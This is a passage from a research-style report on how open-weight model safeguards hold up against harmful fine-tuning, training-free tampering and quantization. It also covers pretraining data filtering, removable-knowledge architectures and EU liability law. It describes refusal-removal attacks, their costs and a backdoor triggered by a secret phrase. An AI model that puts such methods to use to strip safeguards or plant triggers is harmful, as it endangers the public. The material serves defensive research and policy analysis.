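Zloczower and colleagues tested this by running an ordinary harmful fine-tuning attack for longer, without adapting it to any defense. They applied six defenses to four models and attacked each combination at three levels of intensity, for 72 runs. The defenses covered three of the templates but not information removal. At 21 points in each run, the researchers measured harmfulness with the StrongREJECT score and general ability with 600 questions.

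In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with individual increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. Most of the increase usually came early, after about as much training as in an undefended model. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest intensity, the defenses made practically no difference by the end of training. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

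Some other runs at the highest intensity turned out differently:

| Defense and model | Harmfulness | General ability, from release to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 7B | rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 45.1% to 53.7% |
| CTRAP on Zephyr 7B | rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 57.4% to 50.1% |
| VAA on Qwen3 8B | peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241 | 45.5% to 25.5% |
| VAA on Zephyr 7B | never exceeded 0.069 | 42.5% to 37.8% |

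Vaccine gave an attacker the best result, since the model became both more harmful and more capable. VAA prevented that combination on Qwen3. The final model did little better than guessing on four-choice questions, so its harmful answers were probably not very useful.

VAA on Zephyr is the clearest exception to the general pattern, because harmfulness stayed low at all three intensities. But the defended model was much less capable to begin with, scoring 42.5% at release compared with 66.4% for undefended Zephyr, and few developers would accept such a loss. VAA also failed to keep harmfulness low on other models, so its success here may depend on something particular to Zephyr.

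The study could overstate or understate how durable the defenses are. The researchers ran each combination once, although the work on TAR had shown that results can vary a lot from run to run. They used one set of harmful data and one kind of attack, so a different attack might do more damage. They also can't say whether VAA on Zephyr would have withstood a longer attack than the ones they ran.

### Why the defender is at a disadvantage

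A developer must choose a defense before releasing the weights, but an attacker can decide how long to train after seeing the finished model. In the one-weight example, TAR raised the weight to 2.4 so that an attack that lowered it by 0.8 would fail. An attack twice as long might lower the weight by 1.6, to 0.8, and the model would comply.

The developer could simulate longer attacks, but that adds computation to every round of its own training, whereas the attacker has to run the longer attack only once. The attacker can also respond by training even longer. Zloczower and colleagues therefore argue that a durable defense has to withstand more training than its developer used to build and test it.

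An attacker may not need to train the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards designed to resist harmful fine-tuning still broke easily under tampering that involves no training and takes fewer resources. It recommends also testing for such tampering before release.

### Whether extra cost is worth having

Supporters of these defenses can fairly reply that a defense can be useful without being unbreakable. One that turns an hour's work into a week's would stop some people from trying. It might also keep companies that fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes from removing its refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues accept both points, as long as developers specify which people and which changes their defense is meant for.

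TamperBench offers some support for this view. Hossain and colleagues also tried a much weaker attack that was shorter and used only a small share of harmful data. They tuned two of the defenses to resist it. One of them, Booster, lowered the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama 3 8B. The other, TAR, lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the chat version of Llama 3 8B. Against the full-strength attack, neither defense kept any model's score below 0.82.

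The comparison with a lock has a serious flaw for open weights, because once one person removes the refusals and publishes the altered copy, everyone can use it. A defense that raises the work required from one day to ten may therefore delay the first altered copy by nine days and have little effect after that. It would help more if only a few organizations could do the work required, but the evidence so far falls well short of showing that. According to Hossain and colleagues, a review by Casper and colleagues found that developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while tests by other researchers support only several hundred.

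Damage to the model's abilities may hinder attackers for longer than a delay would. If every way of removing the refusals also made the model much less capable, any altered copy an attacker published would be a worse model. Self-destruction is appealing for this reason, and a few of the runs by Zloczower and colleagues ended that way. But an attacker can stop at whichever point offers the best combination of harmfulness and ability, so a defense has to be judged by the whole run, not just the final model.

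Preventing accidental loss of safety behavior is probably the more realistic goal for now. A company that fine-tunes a model in good faith won't keep training until the refusals disappear, and it can test the result and correct it. CRL modestly improved how well safety behavior survived harmless fine-tuning, and it didn't reduce the model's general knowledge.

### Fine-tuning on a provider's computers

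A hosted fine-tuning service removes much of the attacker's advantage, because the provider does the training and keeps the weights. The provider can inspect the data, limit the amount of training, add safety examples, test the finished model and refuse to run it. If a problem appears later, it can repair or withdraw the model. A defense that withstands only a short attack could be useful here, because the provider decides how long the training lasts.

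None of these measures is enough alone. In a 2023 study, Qi and colleagues ran a set of plainly harmful requests through OpenAI's public moderation service, which flagged only 17% of them. GPT-4 flagged them all, so better inspection was already possible. But GPT-4 passed another dataset that contained nothing openly harmful, even though fine-tuning on it removed most refusals. OpenAI's checks have presumably improved since then, but inspecting individual examples can't fully solve the problem if harmless data can also weaken refusals. Inspection also requires customers to let the provider read data that may be private or commercially sensitive.

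Mixing safety examples into the customer's data helped in every case Qi and colleagues tested, but it never fully restored GPT-3.5 Turbo's original safety. With plainly harmful training data, adding an equal number of safety examples lowered the share of most-harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, compared with 1.8% before fine-tuning. With the harmless Alpaca data, adding 500 safety examples lowered the share from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did not lower it further.

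The provider can also repair a model after the customer's training. Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples could restore refusals lost to harmless fine-tuning, which fits their finding that the refusal signal was still there. Starting the model's answer with a refusal-like phrase halved harmful compliance without changing any weights. Deeper damage may be harder to repair. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a model that had learned harmful behavior from a narrow set of images improved only partly after further harmless training. In one example, its score for misaligned behavior fell from 95 to 55.

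A repair is useful only if the provider notices that the model needs one. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a backdoor, a behavior triggered only by a secret phrase in the prompt. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of ordinary test requests, barely more than the original model, but to 63.3% when they included the phrase. A provider that tested this model before letting the customer use it would probably have approved it.

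Inference-time safeguards can still catch some of what those tests miss. The provider can check every answer from a customer's version with the same text classifier it uses for its other models. The provider would have to retest a probe on each customer's version before relying on it, because fine-tuning can make probes fail.

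## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training: Deep Ignorance

TAR and its successors try to suppress dangerous knowledge that a model has already learned. A developer can instead keep the model from learning it by removing dangerous material from the text used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. This method, called pretraining data filtering, has generally withstood later fine-tuning better than safeguards added after pretraining, but nobody has shown that it stops a well-prepared attacker.

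Disabling a model's refusals gives access only to what the model knows. In an example from EleutherAI's post *Deep Ignorance*, a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help anyone build one, even if it never refuses. Unlearning is meant to produce the same ignorance by removing knowledge a model already has, but fine-tuning or even rounding the model's weights can bring that knowledge back.

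### The filter and its cost

The main study of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. As a proxy, they used biology that overlaps with the dangerous kind but is fairly harmless itself.

Deep Ignorance filters the training data in two stages. The first is a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from research papers on the proxy subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in the training data without further checks. In a test, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The second stage is a small classifier that reads the flagged documents and returns the harmless ones to the training data. Building and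 running both stages took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens of text. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list flagged, about 35 million in all, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training data.

### What the filtered models knew

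To measure the proxy knowledge, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions with four answers each. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. In a second version, the model never saw the choices together. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable one as its choice. Guessing would score about 25% on either version.

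| Filter | Proxy biology, multiple choice | Proxy biology, choices hidden | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the answer choices were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They scored above chance when they could see the choices, perhaps because some knowledge got through the filter or because they had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions. Extra practice with the format raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by about two points each, so unfamiliarity with it doesn't explain the gap between them.

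Filtering didn't visibly harm general ability, but it probably didn't improve it either. Nearly all of the gain in the third row comes from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

The models were weak by 2025 standards. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, and they did not train any of the models to chat. Answering exam questions is also very different from helping someone through laboratory work.

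### How much retraining the models withstood

Before any tampering, circuit breakers suppressed the proxy knowledge about as well as filtering did. But O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers but left the filtered models' ignorance unchanged. This may be the study's most useful result for a company that adapts an open model in good faith.

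10,000 steps is not a lot for a deliberate attacker. As the researchers point out, anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would take less than $100 of computing. This assumes the attacker already has suitable data, which may be harder to get than the computing. Producing the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to collect than a proxy.

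Researchers also dispute why the filtered models resisted at all. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) found that the strictly filtered model could relearn its training questions about as fast as the unfiltered one, and proved that missing information alone doesn't guarantee slow relearning. On questions they had not trained on, the filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered model 60%, but the results varied too much across three runs to tell whether that gap is real.

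O'Brien and colleagues tested harmful fine-tuning, harmless fine-tuning and tampering with activations, but not quantization. Later work on filtering has also focused on fine-tuning. One reason to expect filtering to survive quantization is that the comparison model trained without the Harry Potter novels recited no more of them at 4 bits than at full precision. This evidence is indirect and concerns a much narrower subject, so a developer who publishes a filtered model in 4-bit form should still test it.

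### Information from outside the model

A filtered model can use dangerous information that someone else supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A search tool that finds the right page would have much the same effect.

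Circuit breakers helped here because they disrupted the model's use of the passage even when it contained the answer. Models with both safeguards also resisted some other attacks better than models with only one. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract with the questions.

Wrappers could close some of this gap on a hosted model, where a classifier can check the user's documents and the search results before the model reads them. The owner of a downloaded copy can remove the classifier, but doing so does not restore the missing knowledge. The owner can still supply documents, though someone who has already found the right document may not gain much from having a model read it.

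This weakness can be useful to a provider. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of sensitive research only when it serves trusted users, so the same weights could be used for those users and the public.

### Knowledge, attitudes and shared skills

Filtering works less well on attitudes, such as a willingness to be rude or to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained with it. They argue that a precise fact comes from a few documents, which a filter can remove, while a model can be toxic or compliant without any precise knowledge. Consistent with this view, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that one model's refusals failed under tampering that required no further training, even though the model had received safety training during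 pretraining.

Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, conclude that filtering suits whole fields of science or engineering better than attitudes or very narrow topics. Cybersecurity is such a field, but attackers and defenders need mostly the same knowledge, so a model that had never read about software vulnerabilities would be poorly suited to finding and fixing them. Casper and colleagues list this problem as an open question.

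*Deep Ignorance* also describes filtering as ineffective in gpt-oss, based on OpenAI's tests of a version given extra training in biology. The filter may have let too much through, or the model may have relearned the filtered material during the extra training. Such failures are hard to diagnose because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed.

Some specialized biology models have the same problem. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) nevertheless found knowledge related to virulence in Evo 2's activations. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with up to 3 billion weights on data without viral proteins. This made the larger models clearly worse at tasks involving viruses and barely affected other tasks, but about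 $80 of computing restored the lost ability. Filtering protects a specialized model less than a large language model because the specialized model is small and the removed data may be in a public database.

### Finer filters and active suppression

Discarding a whole document because of one paragraph wastes useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent fraction was about one 30th.

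Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made it easier to train a model to refuse questions about the filtered subject, despite the worry that a model may need to understand a subject to recognize such questions. After the same refusal training, their token-filtered model declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without declining more of the other questions. The model trained with document filtering, however, had trouble telling medical questions from the others.

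Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and used some of the removed documents to train against medical knowledge. Ordinary training changes the weights θ to reduce the loss. After every 50 ordinary steps, DETER takes one step in the other direction on medical text. In simplified form:

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × gradient of the loss on retained text

suppression step: θ ← θ + c η × gradient of the loss on medical text

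Here η is the learning rate and c sets the strength of the suppression. In a model with about 1 billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match the unfiltered model's predictions, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. Performance on biology fell somewhat more than with filtering alone, but much less than performance on medicine.

Even after the twentyfold improvement, the attacker needed only about 0.01% as many tokens as the roughly 20 billion the model had trained on. The figures also can't be compared with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Matching another model's predictions on medical articles may depend largely on learning their style and vocabulary, while answering an exam question requires a particular fact. O'Brien and colleagues had tried to go beyond filtering in a different way, by training their models on false information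 about biological threats. This brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models in experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Maiwald and colleagues. But frontier models are far larger than any tested in these experiments, and Casper and colleagues point out that these larger models may learn more from each document a filter misses.

### Knowledge in removable parts

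Filtering produces one model with the same knowledge for every user, but vaccine researchers may need information that a developer wants to keep from the public. Other methods let the model learn the sensitive material but confine that knowledge to weights the developer can delete.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and set aside a small share of the weights for biology. Articles labeled as biology could change only those weights, which the researchers deleted after training. The model then needed 92 million tokens to relearn the biology, the same as a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model treated with an unlearning method needed only 13 million. Training with the set-aside weights took about 6% more computation.

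The method also tolerates labeling mistakes. Once the reserved weights specialize in a subject, unlabeled text about that subject tends to change them more than the rest of the model. By contrast, when a filter's classifier misses a dangerous document, that document becomes part of the training data.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the model. Virology text, for example, always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only some of the time. A developer can later switch each subject's module on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

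In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, GRAM removed knowledge about as well as filtering, and it took a fifth as much compute as training the five filtered models in the comparison. When half of the training data had no labels, GRAM's models knew about as much of the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while filtered models knew about as much as one 85% of the way through. But the researchers tested relearning with only about half a million tokens, and they measured how well the models predicted text, not what they could do. Deleting the cybersecurity module would remove knowledge that defenders need, so GRAM makes it easier to decide who gets that knowledge but doesn't separate its good uses from its bad ones.

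Both methods require training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX, a method for mixture-of-experts models that have already been trained. These models send each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. REX adds new experts, moves hazardous knowledge into them through further training, and then deletes them. On a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion weights, this reduced the WMDP-Bio score by 48 points and changed general knowledge performance by less than three points.

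After another 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the REX model's score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the best competing method's rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But in Jin and colleagues' procedure, the developer does this fine-tuning with the removable experts attached and deletes them afterward. The result is therefore better evidence about a developer's own later training than about what happens when someone fine-tunes the public copy.

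### What developers report using

According to Rathi and Radford, most frontier developers do some basic filtering for safety. Developers have published few details. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) notes that OpenAI has hinted at filtering in GPT-4o as well as in gpt-oss. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies could easily do such work but are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

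In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained a medium-sized model on the rest. Filtering reduced accuracy on questions about such weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its accuracy above chance. Tests of other abilities showed no significant loss. The researchers didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

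Anthropic also collaborated on GRAM. In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company says it has not used the method in any production Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

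## European Union law: the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive

Two European Union laws help determine who is responsible when a safeguard fails or disappears. The AI Act places duties on the companies that make and supply AI, and regulators can enforce those duties before anyone is harmed. The Product Liability Directive gives injured people a right to compensation. A company that weakens a model's refusals may fall outside the AI Act's rules for models but still have to compensate someone the model injures.

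### What the AI Act requires of models

The AI Act has separate rules for AI models and for AI systems, which are the chatbots and other products that companies build with models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single calculations, such as an addition) and it can either generate language or generate images or video from text.

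The provider of such a model must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. None of these duties requires the model to refuse anything. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, for example, on about 15 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per weight per token, that comes to 7×10²³ operations, so the model counts as general-purpose, and its provider has no such duty to make it refuse requests.

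Duties to limit harm apply to providers of models with systemic risk, meaning risk from the most advanced models that could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add other models to the category. Providers of these models must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the models against attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the weights from theft.

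These duties last from the start of pretraining until the model is no longer in use. The Commission treats later changes by the provider, including quantization, as stages in the life of the same model, so a provider that publishes a 4-bit version remains responsible for that version's risks. The Commission will not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to exempt a model, because the underlying risk still needs managing.

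### The open-source exemption

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source license don't have to write the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the training-data summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so publishing the weights of a very large model doesn't reduce its provider's duties.

To qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption, a model's license must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. According to the Commission, disqualifying terms include a restriction to research use and a requirement to get a separate license above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 3 license has such a user limit. A license may, however, include proportionate safety terms that restrict especially dangerous uses. A developer can therefore keep the exemption if it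 prohibits use of its model for cyberattacks, but not if it prohibits all fine-tuning to protect the model's refusals.

### The Code of Practice

The European Commission describes its Code of Practice as a way for companies to comply with the Act's rules on safety, transparency and copyright. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance in other ways, such as by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information.

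The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. It calls for safeguards that are robust enough against adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, given how the provider releases and distributes the model. Examples include filtered training data, input and output filters, refusal training and staged access.

The reference to distribution matters because refusals and a good classifier might be enough for a hosted model, but a provider that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk would have trouble arguing that refusal training alone is robust enough. It would need other evidence, such as tests of the model with its refusals removed, like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. The Code does not specify how many fine-tuning steps a safeguard must withstand, so providers and regulators have to decide how robust is enough for each model.

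### Enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards, order a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

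A recall order can make a provider withdraw a hosted model everywhere in the EU, but for open weights it can only stop further official distribution.

According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fall short.

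### A ban that depends on safeguards

A 2026 amendment to the Act deals with safeguards more directly, but only for one kind of harm. It bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who haven't consented. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, companies had to end these practices by December 2, 2026.

The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as other systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists possible safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, runtime guardrails and filters. Safeguards should match the state of the art, demonstrably reduce the likelihood of such images, and take account of foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification."

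That phrase roughly separates jailbreaks from tampering. A provider should prepare for users who reword a request, but perhaps not for an expert who retrains the model. It is less clear how the phrase applies to someone who downloads a copy that an expert has already altered, since this person modifies nothing. When people get around a safeguard, the provider should take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system, and the regulation gives open-source releases as an example. The provider of a hosted image generator might have to retrain its filter, while the developer of an open one might only be able to publish a better version.

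These explanations are in the regulation's recitals, which guide courts but don't create duties by themselves. There is no equivalent ban for ransomware or weapons.

### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

Under the AI Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when the company that fine-tuned the model becomes a provider. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission proposed that this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the original training computation as an indicator of such a change.

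Suppose a model has 250 billion weights and its provider trained it on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (2.5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ operations

The threshold is then 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning takes about 6 × 2.5×10¹¹, or 1.5×10¹², operations per token, so a company would have to fine-tune the model on about 6.7 trillion tokens to reach it. The table compares this with smaller changes, assuming one pass through the data and, for quantization, two operations per weight for each token of sample text.

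| Change to the model | Operations | Share of the one-third line |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100 examples of 1,000 tokens each | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 0.0000015% |
| Quantization using 1 million tokens of sample text | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 0.000005% |
| Fine-tuning on 305 million tokens | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.0046% |
| Fine-tuning on 6.7 trillion tokens | 10²⁵ | 100% |

The 100 examples match the amount of harmless data that Guo and colleagues used to undo refusals, and the 305 million tokens match the length of the longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues. On a model of this size, even that attack would use less than 1/20,000 of the computation at which the Commission expects a modifier to become a provider.

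If the company doesn't know how much computation the original training took and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk. In this example, that would lower the threshold to 3.3×10²⁴ operations, or about 2.2 trillion tokens. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines leave open whether several smaller modifications count together toward the threshold. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total.

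Some commercial training could exceed the threshold for becoming a provider. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, mentions that training after pretraining may have used 40% of all the computation for OpenAI's o1 model, which would be two thirds as much as pretraining used. A company that used the same proportion of computation to modify another developer's model would qualify as a provider, with duties limited to its modification. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission would presume that the modified version does too.

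### Why the line is so high

The Commission didn't want to burden every company that adapts a model. According to The Stack, a spokesperson told reporters that many European businesses modify existing models and that a small change shouldn't make them take on all of a provider's obligations. The Commission also wanted a test that companies can apply easily, and it chose computation because that is simpler to estimate than a change in risk. It set the threshold relative to the computation used in the original training because fine-tuning on the same data requires more computation for a larger model.

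The Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the criterion today and calls it mainly forward-looking. It also argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification that large will change systemic risk. This suggests that the provider should anticipate smaller, more predictable changes, including removing refusals, in its own risk assessment.

Hacker and Holweg object that computation is a poor measure of danger, since a little fine-tuning can change a model's behavior drastically. They would keep the one-third threshold but add a short risk assessment. A company that fine-tuned a model on harmless industrial data would usually remain outside the provider rules, while one that altered the weights to disable refusals would become a provider, however little computation it used. This seems to fit the technical evidence better, but it requires small companies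 to judge risks that even specialists struggle to predict. Hacker and Holweg accept that full testing would be a heavy burden and suggest a simpler procedure for small firms.

The existing guidelines may already allow a similar result. The one-third threshold is only an indicator, and disabling the refusals of a very capable model could significantly change its systemic risk. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computation. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

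Below the threshold, it is also unclear who must keep the modified model in compliance. Orrick reads the guidelines as implicitly leaving this to the original provider, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. The provider may not know about the modification, so Orrick recommends contracts that require customers to report changes, allow audits and cover any resulting fines. Such contracts are practical for a hosted fine-tuning service, but a provider that imposed them on open weights could lose its open-source exemption.

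A customer who has a model fine-tuned through a hosted service may not count as its modifier. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, and the provider keeps that control.

### What the Product Liability Directive changes

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules on defective products from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, which did not make clear whether software was a product. A model released in 2025 could come under the new rules if its developer later modifies it substantially, because the directive treats a substantial update as a new supply of the product.

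The new Product Liability Directive covers both software on a device and software that people use over the internet. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* reproduces a recital that counts software developers, including providers of AI systems, as manufacturers. Manufacturers are liable for defects even if they weren't careless.

Only individuals can claim under the Product Liability Directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and loss of personal data that isn't used for work. If ransomware locks a hospital's computers, the hospital can't use the directive to recover its losses, though an injured patient might. A family that loses its photographs could have a claim. Hacker and Holweg note that the directive doesn't cover discrimination or damage to reputation, so victims have to rely on national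 law.

According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses and other circumstances. A product isn't defective merely because a better version exists.

Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it supplied the product. It loses this defense if the defect comes from something it still controls, such as an update, a connected service, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer that can supply updates counts as having control. But it isn't responsible if it supplies a safety update and the owner doesn't install it, which matters for open-weight models.

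Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplies it to others, also counts as a manufacturer. If product-safety law defines a substantial modification, that definition applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. The new manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part its modification didn't affect.

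**Open-source software.** The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a model for free would normally be exempt, but a company that builds that model into a paid product would be responsible for its defects. Free weights from a company such as OpenAI are harder to classify, because the company may publish them partly to attract customers.

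The injured person still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. They can also presume a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. A manufacturer's breach of the AI Act could therefore help a claimant, although it isn't settled which of the Act's duties for models count as such requirements.

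It is also unclear whether harmful text can make software defective. In 2021 the Court of Justice decided under the old directive that a printed newspaper wasn't a defective product just because it contained wrong health advice. An AI company might argue that its model's answers are also information. A claimant could reply that the model generates the answers, so a dangerous answer shows a fault in the software itself.

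### National implementation

The directive took effect on December 8, 2024, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives December 9, 2026 as the deadline for national laws to implement it. Courts will apply those national laws. With a few exceptions, countries generally can't give injured people more or less protection than the directive does. If a country misses the deadline, a person there usually can't rely on the directive against a private company. The court would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, which may not be enough if that law clearly excludes software.

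The directive also leaves national negligence law in place. The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make some negligence claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it.

The four cases below assume that the original model has systemic risk and that its developer released it in the EU after December 9, 2026. No court has yet applied the new directive to any of these situations.

### A provider switches off a classifier

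Suppose a provider disables the classifier that screens requests to its hosted model for cyberattacks, because the classifier blocks too many harmless requests. Under the AI Act, the provider must reassess the risk and keep it acceptable, but the Act doesn't require any particular classifier. The provider could use a better-trained model, monitor accounts or limit the change to security firms it has vetted. If it disables the classifier for everyone without reassessing the risk, it probably breaches its duty to manage the risk continuously, even if no attack follows. The Commission could order it to restore the protection.

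Under the Product Liability Directive, the provider can't easily blame events after release, because it controls the model and made the change itself. Suppose a criminal then uses the model to write ransomware that destroys someone's family photographs. The owner would have to show that the model was defective without the classifier and that the classifier would probably have stopped the request. The provider's records from when the classifier was running could be important evidence.

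The criminal's part in the attack doesn't reduce the provider's liability to the victim if the model was also defective. Courts have not yet tested whether members of the public are entitled to expect a general-purpose model to refuse to help someone attack them. The claim would be more straightforward if the provider had switched off a safeguard that protects users from self-harm, because the injured person would be the product's user.

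### A customer deploys without a classifier

A company builds a homework assistant for teenagers on an open-weight model. The model's developer recommends a classifier, but the company leaves it out to save money.

The company is the provider of the AI system, not the model. The European Commission explains that chatbots must tell people they are dealing with AI, while systems with minimal risk have no specific obligations. Systems used for sensitive purposes, such as grading students or screening job applicants, face stricter rules. An ordinary homework assistant probably isn't one of these, so the AI Act may not require the company to install the classifier. The company would need suitable safeguards if the assistant could foreseeably produce the intimate images covered by the new ban.

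The company faces more legal risk under the Product Liability Directive than under the AI Act, because it supplies the finished product. If the assistant encourages a student to try something dangerous and the student is injured, a court could find that a product for teenagers should have had the recommended protection. The company couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the AI Act didn't require a classifier, since a product can be defective without breaking a specific rule.

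The model's developer could also be liable if the model was a defective component. Its best defense would be a clear warning that the model needs additional safeguards for this use. The strength of this defense is untested, particularly when the developer knows that many customers ignore the warning. If both companies are liable, the student can claim the full amount from either. Their contract can determine how they divide the cost, but it can't take away the student's claim.

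### A company sells a quantized copy that refuses less

Suppose a company rounds a model's weights to 4 bits and sells the smaller version. It performs about as well as the original but complies with many requests the original refuses, as several 4-bit models have done in tests.

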